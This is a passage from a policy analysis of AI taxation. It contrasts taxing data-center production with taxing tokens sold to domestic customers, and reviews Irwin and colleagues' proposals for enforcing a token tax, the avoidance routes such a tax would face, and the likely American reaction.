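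ITIF argues that an American tax would shift investment abroad without changing the worldwide pace of AI development. This is most plausible for a tax on hardware while chips are scarce, because foreign buyers would take the chips that American companies did not. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If makers can sell every chip they produce, an American tax would affect who gets the chips more than how many are made, so it would be a poor way to achieve some supporters' goal of slowing AI worldwide. Over a longer period, lower American demand could discourage chip makers from expanding, which would slow development abroad too.

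### Taxing AI where the customer is

A government can avoid much of the relocation problem by taxing use instead of production. Suppose an accounting firm in Ohio buys $100 of tokens. If the government taxes the receipts of American data centers at 3%, the provider can avoid the tax by running the model in Mexico. If it taxes tokens sold to American customers at the same rate, the provider owes $3 wherever the data center is. American data centers could also still compete for foreign customers if Congress exempted exports.

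Britain's digital services tax works roughly this way. Amazon and Google kept selling in Britain and raised their charges, as the previous section described. A token tax could still leave less money for training by lowering sales or profits, but it would give developers no tax reason to train elsewhere.

Irwin and colleagues propose this kind of tax and describe how a government could enforce it. They would apply it only to final consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood would, and exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold. The main problem they address is that a developer knows how many tokens its model processed, while the customer and the tax authority see only the result. They would have cloud companies, which run the models on developers' behalf, check the developers' reports in up to three stages:

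1. The cloud company keeps its own record of token use, and the tax authority compares it with what the developer reported.
2. If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on average token use for that type of model. Irwin and colleagues take this idea from Norway, where the government taxes oil at a standard price.
3. If the standard amount doesn't work either, the developer has to show outside auditors how its model generates text, so that they can count the tokens themselves.

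Only the third stage would work today, and it would require companies to reveal valuable trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues describe the first two as unsolved research problems, because a developer could split the same text into fewer tokens for its tax report, secretly use a cheaper model or hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning. Checking is also less independent when one company owns both the model and the data center, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to the combined company, but it would keep the records used to check its own tax.

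Much of this may be unnecessary for the tax they propose. A percentage of the billed price depends on sales revenue, which tax authorities already check against invoices, bank records and company accounts. The number of tokens matters more under a fixed charge per token, or when a company gives its AI away.

Open-weight models that companies run themselves are a bigger gap, because no cloud company can report their use. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. This would take years of negotiation and bring back the problem of deciding which computing is AI. The gap would matter a good deal for a tax on business use, such as Casar's, but less for the consumer-only tax that Irwin and colleagues prefer, because few households own the equipment to run a large model.

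Customers can also avoid the tax by appearing to buy from another country. A multinational bank could have a foreign subsidiary buy its tokens and send the results to employees in New York. Tax authorities face similar arrangements with other digital services, and could base the tax on where the employees work instead of where the invoice is sent. Few companies would reorganize their purchasing to save 3%, but more would do it to save 30%.

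Governments outside the United States have to consider how Washington would react to a token tax. Irwin and colleagues note that it threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and recommend that groups of countries adopt token taxes together. The United States would be in a stronger position to adopt one because most leading developers are based there and few of them could afford to give up American customers.

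Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on chips' arithmetic operations. These ratings are judgments, and Irwin and colleagues say the tax's economic effects still need to be modeled. To limit the damage, they would phase the tax in only once AI profits became very large. That would protect young companies and give developers time to plan, but the tax would raise little or nothing in the early years, when Casar and Johnson most want to slow job losses.
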